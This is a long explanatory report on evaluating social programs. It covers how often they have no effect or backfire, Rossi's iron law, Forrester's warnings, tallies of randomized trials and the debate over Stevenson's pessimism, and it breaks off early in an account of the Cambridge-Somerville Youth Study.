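# How often social programs backfire and how often they have no effect

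## What is the difference between a program that fails and one that backfires?

Social programs are organized attempts, mostly by governments and charities, to change how people's lives turn out, such as job training for the unemployed or counseling for teenagers in trouble with the police. Evaluators have studied such programs seriously since the 1960s. Many careful studies find no measurable effect, and some find that a program worsened the problem it was meant to solve. The American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social program is zero. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 1971 that well-meant interventions in social systems tend to fail or do harm. A newer worry is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that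 made people needed. Both warnings are relevant to it because many measures against it would also be social programs.

In this report, a program fails if it leaves people about where they would have been without it. A program backfires if it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, as when a course for unemployed people leaves fewer of them in work than would have been without it. Many researchers call this an iatrogenic effect, after the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

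### The missing comparison

A program's net impact is the difference between what happens to its participants and what would have happened to them without it. Suppose 40% of the participants in a job-training course have a job when it starts, and 60% have one a year later. Employment in a similar group who never took the course also rises from 40% to 60%, because the local economy improves or because people out of work tend to find a job eventually. The course's net impact is then zero. If employment in the comparison group had risen to 65%, the net impact would be minus 5 percentage points, and the course would have backfired even though more of its participants had jobs than at the start.

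*Designing Reliable Impact Evaluations* (Orr, Bell and Klerman, 2011) describes the National JTPA Study, which tested US federal job training with over 20,000 applicants in 16 local programs. Among applicants whom the study kept out of the program, average earnings reached their lowest point in the month before they applied, then rose over 18 months to about double that level. People often apply for training just after losing a job, so many were likely to earn more later even without it. An evaluator who only compared trainees' earnings before and after the program would have credited that recovery to the training.

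The JTPA evaluators could see the recovery because they had run a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the program. The two groups therefore differ at the start only by accident, whether in motivation, health or anything else, recorded or not. If they later diverge, the cause is either the program or chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

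Often nobody can or will hold a lottery, so evaluators use weaker designs. J-PAL's *Why & When to Randomize* lists several, including the before-and-after comparison and statistical matching, which pairs each participant with a similar outsider. It also lists difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another, and regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of an eligibility cutoff. Each design relies on an assumption that a lottery would make unnecessary. Matching on recent earnings, for instance, can pair a trainee who has just lost a good welding job with an outsider who always earns little. The welder's pay recovers while the outsider's stays low, so the training looks effective even if it did nothing.

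Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Orr and colleagues report that more than half a dozen evaluations of the main federal training program of the 1970s produced widely different results from essentially the same data. They also cite a review of 17 studies in which researchers had estimated one program's effect with and without a lottery, and the results often differed by enough to change policy. A well-known matching analysis did reproduce a trial's result closely, but a later reanalysis found that slight changes to the method gave quite different numbers. Orr and colleagues argue that the weaker designs sometimes succeed, but that nobody can tell when without a trial of the same program.

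The error can hide a backfire or make a helpful program look like one. Suppose the course recruits people with poor prospects, only 50% of whom would have found work without it, and raises that share to 55%. If 60% of an ordinary comparison group find work, the course will look harmful even though it helped.

### Chance, significance and power

Even a perfect lottery leaves chance differences between the groups. If the invented trial had 500 people in each group and employment was 60% in both, the estimated effect would be zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about minus 6 to plus 6 points. (The method used to calculate this interval captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 studies.) The result would therefore be equally compatible with a course that raises employment by 5 points and one that lowers it by 5.

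Researchers call a difference statistically significant when one at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the program did nothing. That probability is the p-value, and the one-in-twenty cutoff is a convention. People often misread p-values. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reports that the American Statistical Association issued six principles on them that year, including that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. A significant difference can also be small. With 100,000 people in each group, a measured gain of half a point would pass the test.

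Evaluators report a program's net impact on a common scale, called an effect size. The usual unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's outcomes spread. If annual earnings have a standard deviation of $10,000 and training adds $1,000, the effect size is 0.1, which can be compared with the effect of a reading program on test scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use the odds ratio. If police arrest 25% of the program group and 20% of the comparison group, the odds of arrest are 1 to 3 and 1 to 4, and the odds ratio is 1.33. A ratio above 1 means the event is more likely with the program, which is a benefit if the event is getting a job but a harm if it is being arrested.

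Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The invented trial has low power. If the course truly raised employment from 60% to 65%, a trial with 500 people per group would find a significant effect only about 37% of the time. The evaluators would need nearly 1,500 people per group to reach the customary 80%. With 500 per group, they would be about as likely to miss a backfire that lowered employment by 5 points as a success that raised it by 5.

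Some evaluators make this worse by testing in one direction only. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, note that in a one-sided test any effect opposite to the predicted one is nonsignificant, however large it is. A researcher who tests only for benefit will therefore report a backfire as "no significant effect".

### Five results that people lump together

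Critics and defenders may both say that any of the following programs "didn't work". The figures, again invented, are the true employment rates a year later, which an evaluator can only estimate.

| Result | With the course | Without it | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 60% | The course changes nothing |
| Effect too small to detect | 62% | 60% | A real gain, but 500 people per group will rarely reveal it |
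| Backfire | 55% | 60% | The course keeps people out of work |
| Side effect | 65% | 60% | More people work, but trainees run up debts |
| Harm to a subgroup | 62% | 60% | Adults gain 5 points; young people, a fifth of the group, lose 10 |

No effect and an undetected effect are the hardest pair to separate, because both usually produce a null result, an estimate that cannot be told apart from zero. Murphy and colleagues read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign that the effect was absent. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The 76% to 85% figure includes articles with soft wording, such as "the groups were similar", which a more lenient reader would not count. Still, a tally of "failed" programs that relies on authors' own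 summaries will include many inconclusive studies. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* argues that confusing the two has held back progress on short counseling sessions for heavy drinkers.

In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, the biologist Lewis Halsey (2025) recommends the equivalence test, which can show that a program has no effect large enough to matter. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. Suppose the smallest change in employment that matters is 3 percentage points. If a trial with 500 people per group finds equal employment in both groups, the 90% interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 5 points, and the trial is inconclusive. With 5,000 per group, the interval extends less than 2 points either way, and the evaluators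 can fairly conclude that the course makes no meaningful difference. This result also rules out a meaningful backfire, which the smaller trial could not do.

A program backfires when it worsens the problem it was meant to solve, whereas a side effect harms something else. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a 1988 study of arguments against reform by the economist Albert Hirschman, makes this distinction. It uses "futility" for the claim that a reform changes nothing and "perversity" for the claim that it produces the opposite of its aim. The claim that a reform does harm elsewhere is milder but harder to settle, because someone has to weigh unlike things, such as jobs against debts. A program backfires only if the harmful reaction to it outweighs its benefit, and Hirschman points out that the reaction may only reduce the benefit. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless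 and so cause some accidents, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise.

A program can harm some participants even when its average effect looks acceptable. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines the average effect as the mean of the differences between each person's outcome with the program and without it. A job course could therefore have an average effect of zero because it changed nobody's outcome, or because it got a hundred people into work and kept another hundred out. The JTPA trial provides a real but uncertain example. Orr and colleagues report that the adult programs were cost-effective, while the youth programs had no discernible benefit and may have harmed young people with arrest records. Congress cut the youth program by 90% and kept the money for adults. An evaluator who had pooled everyone would have missed the difference between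 the two groups. But subgroup estimates are noisy because subgroups are small, and a researcher who checks enough of them will eventually find one that seems to have been harmed.

### Forrester's claim and its two parts

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that human intuition developed in simple settings, where causes are close to their symptoms, and that it misleads people about societies, where effects feed back into their causes. Lawmakers therefore intervene where it seems obvious to do so. Many of their programs prove ineffective, he wrote, and "at times programs cause exactly the reverse of desired results." In a later essay, *The Next Great Frontier*, he wrote that the structure of social systems leads people into "ineffective and even counter-productive action."

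Forrester made two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first, about futility, is that social systems are "inherently insensitive to most policy changes" that people choose. The second, about backfire, is that every social system has a few sensitive points where a push does change its behavior, and that people who find one will probably follow their intuition and push it the wrong way.

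Hirschman remarks that it is hard to accuse one reform of both doing nothing and doing the opposite of what it should, and that different critics usually make the two charges. Across many programs, both charges can be true. Suppose that 90 of 100 interventions act on insensitive points and do nothing. Of the ten that act on sensitive points, six go the wrong way and four the right way. Failure is then normal and backfire is rare, but backfires still outnumber successes. Comparing backfires with successes tests the second half of Forrester's claim, while a long list of null results supports only the first half. The phrase "often make matters worse" can therefore be far from what Forrester wrote, since on his picture harm could be common among the programs that have any effect and uncommon among programs as a whole.

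Hirschman called Forrester's article an example of "intellectual terrorism". He took it to mean that any attempt to improve society only makes matters worse, which is a stronger claim than Forrester's "at times". He also argued that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. And he distrusted stories of backfire. Most local accounts held that a 1936 Colombian land reform had driven tenants off the land it was meant to give them, but Hirschman examined the record and concluded that the law had real achievements.

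Forrester already answers the point about learning in his article. When a remedy makes a problem worse, he says, people have trouble seeing that the remedy is the cause, so they respond to the growing problem with more of it. Who is right depends largely on whether anyone has a comparison group. The managers of the invented course saw employment rise by 20 points. They would have seen the same rise if the course were keeping people out of work, so they would have had no sign of a problem to correct.

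Forrester's claim is harder to test for two other reasons. He held that policies which help for the first five to ten years usually do damage later, and a trial that follows people for 18 months is too short to test that. He was also writing about whole systems. If trainees take jobs that members of the comparison group would otherwise have found, the trial will show a gain in employment even though no more people in the town have jobs.

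Programs that have no effect call for a different response from programs that backfire. If most programs do nothing, they waste money and time that might have gone to a better program. It then makes sense to run many low-cost trials, measure the results, and keep the few programs that work. Giving a weak program more staff or hours is also a reasonable experiment. If programs often backfire, each trial may harm people, and adding staff or hours may increase the harm. Every trial then needs a small pilot, early checks on the target outcome, and a rule for stopping. The case for doing nothing by default is also stronger.

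If intuitive policies reliably backfired, policymakers could expect to gain by doing the opposite, whereas reversing a policy that has no effect would not help. Forrester reasoned this way about world development. The common answer was faster industrialization, but he saw hope only in slowing it down.

Precaution has drawbacks too, Hirschman argued in a later essay for The American Prospect. He described a memorandum on a plan to collect child support directly from absent fathers' wages, which listed every unwelcome reaction its author could think of, from fathers taking off-the-books jobs to fathers assuming new identities. Hirschman observed that such a list gives a reformer very little idea of how often any of those reactions will happen.

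## Is the expected effect of a large social program zero?

Forrester's claim that social systems barely respond to most policies has a counterpart among people who measure programs for a living. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summed up two decades of American evaluations in four "laws". He named them after materials of different durability, as a rough guide to how well each would hold up:

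- The iron law: the "expected value of any net impact assessment" of a large social program is zero. (An expected value is an average over many cases, so it is also the best guess about a program that nobody has tested yet.)
- The stainless steel law: the better the design of an evaluation, the more likely it is to find a net impact of zero.
- The brass law: the more a program sets out to change individuals, the more likely it is to have no net impact.
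- The zinc law: "Only those programs that are likely to fail are evaluated."

Rossi based his laws on a run of disappointing results. Federal retraining had not raised participants' earnings, most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods had done little better than the old ones. Rossi added that a few evaluations had found effects in the wrong direction. But he also called his laws "slightly overdrawn" and the iron one "somewhat spongy", and he listed exceptions. Pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had greatly improved their lives. Federally subsidized family planning clinics had reduced births. Psychotherapy patients were a third of a standard deviation better off than people who had no therapy.

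Rossi (2003) retreated further in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, telling a conference that his earlier paper had caused him "considerable embarrassment". He said the laws sounded as if they rested on data, when he had only formed a strong impression from reading many evaluations. He no longer thought the iron and stainless steel laws could "be taken seriously as originally stated", because credible evaluations had by then shown that some programs work. He still believed that most evaluations found no effect or a trivial one, but again without firm numbers. The iron law is therefore one expert's impression and needs checking against actual counts.

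### Why Rossi thought programs failed

Rossi argued that a program can fail because its designers misunderstand the problem, because they understand it but choose the wrong remedy, or because an agency delivers the right remedy badly. He blamed the misunderstandings partly on thin social science and partly on the designers, mostly legislators and judges, whom he called amateurs. For instance, many prison programs treated criminality as a personality disorder. Personality might help explain why some people steal and others don't, but it cannot explain why American crime rose so steeply in the 1970s, because Americans' personalities did not change much in ten years.

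His other examples are more concrete. In one federal experiment, poor households could get a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing. Few did, because moving costs used up most of the subsidy and homes that the tenants thought were fine failed the official standards. In Houston, police officers telephoned crime victims to ask how they were doing and offer help. Most of the victims wanted their stolen property back, which the police could not arrange, and the calls did not improve their opinion of the police. California ran group counseling in its prisons with guards as the counselors, and asked the prisoners to be candid in front of them. When Minneapolis and Washington, D.C., stopped treating public drunkenness as a crime, they asked the police to take drunk people to detoxification centers instead of jail. Officers didn't make these trips because they did not count toward their arrest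 records.

In one of Rossi's cases, researchers in Baltimore gave newly released prisoners small payments for three months, and the re-arrest rate fell by 8 percent. The Department of Labor then ran large trials in Texas and Georgia to test whether an ordinary agency could get the same result. State employment offices made the payments under their usual rules for unemployment benefits, so anyone who found a job lost the payments. Recipients stayed out of work longer than the comparison group, which pushed re-arrests back up. An evaluator would record no effect, although the program had helped and harmed the same group about equally.

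### Two ways to average zero

The effects of different programs can cancel out in the same way. The average effect would be zero if no school program had any effect, but also if half of them raised test scores by 0.1 standard deviations and the other half lowered them by 0.1. The iron law would hold in both cases, so we can't infer from it alone how often programs backfire.

A count of successes does not separate the two worlds very well either. Suppose each trial's 95% confidence interval is 0.3 standard deviations wide, which is about average for large school trials. In the first world, chance alone will make 2.5% of the trials significantly positive and 2.5% significantly negative. In the second world, about 13% will be significantly positive, 13% significantly negative and 74% null. An analyst who sorts the second world's trials into "worked" and "didn't work" will report that 87% of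 programs didn't work, even though every program has some effect. The spread of the results is more useful. If they differ by more than measurement noise can explain, the programs' true effects differ too.

### What the later counts found

Others have since done the counting that Rossi had not. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, which promoted trials in government, counted the results of trials funded by the US Education Department's research institute in *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013). A team at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation did the same on its website, Straight Talk on Evidence, for the Labor Department and for trials of entire federal programs. Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill did an earlier count of federal programs, which the Harvard economist Jeffrey Liebman cites in his Vital City essay *When ‘Can’t Miss’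 Programs Fail*.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) pooled school trials from one British and one American funder. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) drew on a 2006 survey of crime trials by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder.

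| Who counted | What they counted | What they counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Coalition | 90 education programs, 2002–2013 | Significant gain above 0.06 standard deviations on the most policy-relevant outcome, at the last follow-up | 11 (12%) |
| Straight Talk on Evidence | Labor Department trials, 1992–2013 | More than a "weak" gain | About 25% |
| Baron and Sawhill | The ten most recent trials of large federal programs as of 2010 | More than a "weak" gain | 1 (10%), and that one modest |
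| Straight Talk on Evidence | All 13 completed trials of whole federal programs, to about 2018 | Gain on a key outcome that lasted after the program | 2 (15%) |
| Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | 141 school trials, 1.2 million pupils | Significant gain on a main outcome | 23%; average gain 0.06 standard deviations |
| Stevenson | 122 crime trials over 50 years, each with 100 or more people | Significant effect in the desired direction | 29 (24%) |
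| DellaVigna and Linos | 126 government nudge trials, 23 million people | No cutoff; they averaged the effects | Average gain 1.4 percentage points |

By these rules, somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of tested programs succeed, and the share depends a good deal on the rule. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found significant gains in 29% of their American trials, against the Coalition's 12%. The two samples overlap, because those American trials came from a center within the institute whose trials the Coalition counted. But the Coalition discarded very small gains and looked only at the last follow-up, by which time some effects had faded. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis accepted any significant gain, and picked one main outcome at random when a trial had several. They also had five more years of trials.

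A bigger problem is that success counts don't distinguish small effects from no effects. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that their trials had, on average, only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If all 141 programs had raised scores by that amount, about 23% of the trials would have found a significant effect, which is exactly the share that did. The count is therefore equally compatible with most programs doing nothing and with all of them having a small effect.

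Averages are more helpful here, and they contradict the iron law as Rossi worded it. The 95% confidence interval for the average school program runs from 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, which excludes zero. The average nudge also has a small effect that chance can't explain. But Rossi was not far off. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations, the middle of that range, is about a quarter of the progress in reading that American pupils make between fifth and sixth grade, and a well-known synthesis of ordinary education research had put the typical effect at 0.40. Whether a gain of 0.06 is worthwhile depends mostly on what the program costs.

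Many of the school trials were inconclusive. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which is how many times more likely its data would be if the program worked about as well as one might hope than if it did nothing. They treated Bayes factors between one third and three as uninformative. About 40% of the trials fell in that range, 38% favored no effect and 23% favored a benefit. That is a poor return, given that the British funder was spending around £500,000 per trial and the typical trial included over 2,000 pupils.

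Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also estimated that 68% of the variation between results reflected differences in true effects and the rest was noise. Some school programs are therefore clearly better than the average of 0.06 and others are worse, though we can't tell from this estimate how many have effects below zero. Almost nothing they checked, including pupils' age, the subject and the cost, predicted which programs had larger effects. The one exception was that British trials run under ideal conditions had slightly larger effects than those run under ordinary ones.

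### Whole federal programs

The trials of entire federal programs are the fairest test of the iron law, because those programs are closest to what Rossi had in mind. Straight Talk on Evidence points out that a footnote in his paper limits the law to programs that an established government agency runs across a region or the country, which leaves out small demonstrations and programs run by their inventors.

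Eleven of the 13 had no significant lasting benefit. One was the Teacher Incentive Fund, which gave school districts $1.8 billion between 2006 and 2012 to pay bonuses to effective teachers and principals. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that after four years, pupils in the program's schools had gained a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The clearest success was National Guard Youth ChalleNGe, a residential program for teenagers who had dropped out of high school. Three years later, its participants were earning 20% more than the comparison group. The other success was the adult half of the JTPA training program, which raised earnings by 5% to 10%. Straight Talk on Evidence at first counted Early Head Start, a program for poor families with babies and toddlers, as a modest success, but reversed that judgment when a follow-up found that the gains had disappeared by age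 ten.

The other 11 programs may still fund some useful work. Most give money to local organizations to spend as they like, so the average covers good centers, ineffective ones and perhaps some harmful ones. Similarly, charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, do not raise achievement on average, but several good trials have found large gains at one chain, the Knowledge Is Power Program (KIPP).

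These trials also compare each program with whatever people would have found for themselves. In the main trial of Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children, about a third of the comparison group went to a different preschool. A result near zero therefore means that Head Start is not much better than the local alternatives, and doesn't show that preschool has no effect. The same is true of many of the school trials, where the comparison group kept its usual lessons.

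Weak results are also common outside government. Straight Talk on Evidence cites a report that 80% to 90% of some 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect. In several fields of medicine, larger trials have overturned 50% to 80% of promising early results. Forrester thought interventions fail because of how social systems in particular are built. If changes to a search engine fail about as often as changes to a school, a high failure rate is weak evidence for his explanation. It may just be hard to improve something that many people have already tried to improve.

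### Why effects shrink in better and bigger studies

Rossi's stainless steel law has held up better than his iron one. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite a review of education research that found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations in randomized experiments and 0.23 in weaker designs. David Roodman, writing for the Center for Global Development, saw the same pattern in research on microfinance (small loans to poor people), where better studies found smaller effects. The Coalition's count also fits, though the numbers are small. Positive effects appeared in 4 of the 13 programs whose trials had major flaws, compared with 7 of the 77 whose trials were sound.

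The nudge trials best explain why this happens. In academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. In the two government units, DellaVigna and Linos report, the average was 1.4 points, or 8% more people than before. They had results for all 126 trials the units had run, and knew of only 16 that had been written up as academic papers.

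They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points, and many researchers test it in trials so small that only an estimate of 8 points or more counts as significant. Most of them find no significant effect and don't publish. A few get estimates of 8 or 10 points by chance and publish them. Nobody has cheated, but every published estimate is more than five times too large. When a government then tries the nudge on a million people and gets 1.4 points, the effect seems to have shrunk at scale, although it was always 1.4 points.

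This implies that much of the apparent shrinkage comes from inflated early estimates, though some of it is probably real. In Chicago, the Becoming a Man program taught teenage boys to slow down and think before reacting. Stevenson recounts that its early evaluation found a 45% to 50% fall in arrests for violent crime, but the effect on later groups was close to zero. The evaluators suspected that the program had run short of skilled counselors as it grew. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* treats such cases as a reason to study how agencies deliver programs rather than to give up on them.

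Hawaii's Project HOPE suggests that good delivery is not always enough. The program sent people on probation to jail immediately if they failed a drug test, but only for a day or so. An early trial found large falls in drug use and time behind bars, and within a few years officials had copied the idea in about 160 places. Trials at five sites then found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. Supporters credited the original success to an unusually gifted judge. But when researchers ran another trial in Hawaii with the same judge, the program group failed fewer drug tests than the comparison group but had the same overall arrest rate and spent as long in jail.

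The stainless steel law is wrong in one respect. Good evaluations usually produce lower estimates because they remove bias, but they also tend to be large, which makes it easier to tell a small effect from zero. The government nudge trials were better than the academic ones, and they precisely measured an effect that was small but not zero.

### Stevenson's argument and its critics

Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks the long run of null results is evidence against what she calls the engineer's view, the belief that society resembles a machine and that experiments can show which levers to pull. She argues that "stabilizers" push people back toward the path they were already on, and that "cascades", in which one small change sets off a chain of improvements, are rare. A job program might in theory lead a former prisoner from a job to a home and then to a life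 without drugs, but few programs have such effects. When a program does succeed, its success often depends on local conditions that don't exist elsewhere.

Stevenson's most persuasive evidence comes from attempts to repeat famous results. Rossi had listed the Minneapolis domestic violence experiment among his exceptions. Police there arrested some suspects and separated or advised others, and those they arrested reoffended less over the next six months. Many jurisdictions went on to require arrest. She reports that only one of six later trials in other cities found a significant benefit. Multisystemic therapy, which works with young offenders and their families, did very well in four trials run by its inventor. A later review of 15 trials found a small average effect, which fell to about zero after the reviewers corrected for publication bias.

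Her use of the 122 crime trials is weaker. She accepts that many of them were too small, but argues that this can't explain the results. She says that even if each trial had only a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, 40% of the results should have been significant if the programs worked, and only 24% were. This shows that some of the programs lacked a worthwhile effect, but not that most did. With the same 40% chance of detection, 24% of the results would also be significant if 57% of the programs worked and the rest did nothing. With an 80% chance, the share of programs that worked would be 28%. Unpublished failures would lower both estimates of that share by an unknown amount.

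She also notes that 77 of the 122 estimates pointed in the desired direction, which she calls "better than a coin flip, but not much". But 122 coin flips would produce 77 or more heads only about once in 400 tries. Unless missing studies account for the excess, the average crime program in the survey helped a little, much as the average school program did.

Stabilizers are harder to assess, because Stevenson says the word only restates her findings more abstractly and does not explain them. Still, if stabilizers exist, effects should appear and then fade, a pattern that a simple count of failures can't show. Effects often do fade. Job Corps, a federal program for disadvantaged young people, raised earnings for several years before the gains disappeared, and Early Head Start's benefits faded too. Summer jobs for teenagers in Chicago reduced violence for over a year but had no effect in the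 second and third years. The exceptions are mostly among the young. Children whose families moved to less poor neighborhoods before they turned 13 earned more as adults, and a few small preschool programs had benefits that lasted for decades.

If stabilizers are as strong as Stevenson thinks, they should also protect people from bad programs. The forces that return a trainee to low earnings after a helpful course should also restore a trainee's earnings after a harmful one. Her view therefore fits Forrester's claim that social systems are insensitive to most policies, but it doesn't support his claim that intuitive policies make things worse.

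The online magazine Vital City devoted most of an issue to replies. Few contributors denied that most trials disappoint, but they disagreed about what to conclude, which was the main dispute. The health economist Sherry Glied, in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, blamed researchers' expectations. Most new ideas fail in every field, she wrote, including more than 98% of the drugs that academics study before human trials begin. She added that social problems are very old, so people have already adopted most remedies that work well, and any left to discover are likely to have modest effects. Her example is health insurance. Stevenson had cited a lottery for public insurance in Oregon that had no significant effect on physical health. Two later studies, with samples of over 4 million and nearly 9 million people, found that insurance does reduce deaths. The effect was too small in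 percentage terms for earlier studies to detect, but it amounts to many thousands of lives saved a year.

Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, objected that Stevenson judged programs by whether they transform lives. He argued that a 5% or 10% improvement is worth having and that several can add up. He pointed to street lighting, the greening of vacant lots, and extra police patrols at crime hot spots, all of which have reduced crime in trials. These examples also fit Rossi's brass law quite well, since they change places rather than individuals. Cognitive behavioral therapy for offenders, another of his examples, doesn't fit the law because it aims to change individuals.

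A third contributor, in Vital City's *Causal Research*, complained that people misuse the word "replicate". Each domestic violence trial compared arrest with the local police's previous practice, which differed from city to city, so different results are unsurprising. The later trials also showed which people arrest helped and which it harmed, and led two researchers to recommend repealing the mandatory arrest laws. On this view, the mistake was changing the law after a single trial.

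Liebman's view was closer to Stevenson's. He was struck by how often even the most admired programs now fail when agencies take care to deliver them properly. His examples include a celebrated program in Camden, New Jersey, that coordinated care for the heaviest users of hospitals, and the South Carolina expansion of the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers. Straight Talk on Evidence had used the nurse program as "Exhibit A" in persuading federal officials to fund home visiting. Liebman proposed that trials should usually include a third group who receive the cost of the program in cash, since a program isn't worth running if it helps people no more than the cash would.

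Stevenson suggests that people who want larger changes may have to attempt systemic reform, although nobody can pilot a whole system first. In a reply that appears in Conversable Economist's *pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024), Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig mocked this as the "you only live once" approach to policy. A lack of evidence that small reforms work does not show that a large one will. *The limits of death star thinking*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, adds that legislators hold the engineer's view too. They write rules on the assumption that doing X will produce Y, and are also usually disappointed.

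Some gains have survived repeated testing. Stevenson herself points to city-run summer jobs for teenagers, which have reduced trouble with the law in Boston, Chicago, New York and Philadelphia. These jobs do not seem to raise later wages or keep anyone in school longer, so their benefits do not appear to cascade into other parts of life, but they are easy to run and work at scale. Straight Talk on Evidence adds the KIPP schools and the job training program Per Scholas, whose large earnings gains for low-income workers held up in a second round of testing. A funder who could identify such programs in advance would do much better than average, but so far the only reliable way to find them has been to test many programs and discard most of them.

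### The programs that nobody evaluates

These counts cover only programs that somebody chose to test. Rossi's zinc law, which he meant as a joke, is that only programs likely to fail are evaluated. He conceded that nobody can verify it, since the only way to be fairly sure that a program works is to evaluate it, but he thought it contained some truth. No one has run a trial to find out whether Social Security raises the incomes of retired people, because it sends them money every month. When the government experimented with a guaranteed income in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers wanted to know about side effects, such as whether recipients would work less, rather than whether the payments would give poor families more income.

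Stevenson also excludes direct, mechanical effects from her argument, like feeding hungry people or employing someone for as long as a subsidy lasts. Researchers test the more speculative effects, such as whether a subsidized job leads to a better one or keeps someone out of prison. Glied's argument about old problems implies further selection, because the remedies that worked best became ordinary institutions long ago and are now part of the "usual services" that new programs are compared with.

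The distortion could be large. Suppose a country has 100 programs, of which 40 obviously work. Evaluators test the other 60 and find that 12 work. The published success rate would be 20%, although 52% of all the programs work.

Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction and should make the tested programs better than average. The British school funder accepts only proposals with some prior evidence, and replication trials test the ideas that looked best the first time. Many ordinary programs never get a serious test. Rossi believed that small firms and local agencies carry out the great majority of evaluations, mostly to satisfy funders, and that their designs are too poor to show anything. As a result, he said, nobody knows whether most programs are worth their cost, though he added that this doesn't make them worthless.

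The success rates in the table are therefore a reasonable starting guess for a new program meant to change people's lives indirectly, through training, counseling, information or incentives, but a bad one for a program that gives people money or something else they need. The rates are also an uncertain guide to harm, because ethics rules discourage trials that are likely to leave participants appreciably worse off. Programs that experts already suspect of doing damage are less likely to be tested, so the backfires found in trials are mostly unexpected.

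## Did the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study harm the boys it tried to help?

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a trial of counseling in two working-class areas of Massachusetts, is the most famous example of a social program that unexpectedly backfired. There is evidence that it harmed the boys, but that evidence is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. Counselors befriended several hundred boys in the hope of keeping them out of crime. Thirty years after the program ended, the men who had taken part seemed worse off than similar men who had not. Criminologists have cited the result ever since as a warning that well-intended programs can do damage.

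### Cabot's experiment

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded the study in 1935. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), he was reacting to research on men from a Massachusetts reformatory, 80% of whom had reoffended after 5 to 15 years. Cabot dismissed attempts to reform delinquents as "foolish pea-shooters" and wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble with the law. He proposed "directed friendship", or steady support from an adult outside the family, which is close to what people now call mentoring.

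Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred nearly 2,000 boys to the study. To avoid marking the participants as delinquents, the staff chose roughly equal numbers of boys whom teachers rated "average" and "difficult". Psychologists scored the boys on 142 traits, including health, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and sorted 650 of them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor and which would receive no special services, making the study the first randomized trial in criminology.

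The program ran from June 1939 to December 1945, and the boys were between 5 and 13 years old when it began. The counselors, most of them trained social workers, visited each boy about twice a month for an average of 5.5 years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that over half of the boys were tutored, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. These methods were common in the welfare work of the time, so the results are relevant to other programs too.

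In 1942, wartime shortages forced the staff to shrink the study. They dropped 72 boys from the program, along with each boy's match in the comparison group. Almost every later result comes from the remaining 253 pairs, or 506 boys.

### The first two follow-ups

Edwin Powers, who directed the study for most of the 1940s, and Helen Witmer ran the first follow-up in 1948, when the participants were 14 to 22. They checked court records for all 325 original pairs. Among the counseled boys, 96 had appeared in court, on a total of 264 charges, compared with 92 boys and 216 charges in the comparison group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Fewer of the counseled boys had gone to institutions for older offenders (8 against 15), but those numbers are very small. People involved in the program thought its benefits would probably appear as the boys matured.

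Joan and William McCord examined the men's outcomes again in 1956, when the men were in their twenties. Of the 253 men in each group, 107 of the counseled men had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 in the comparison group, but the comparison group had more convictions in total, 344 to 315. About 10% of all the men had become alcoholics, with no significant difference between the groups. *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959) therefore reported a second null result.

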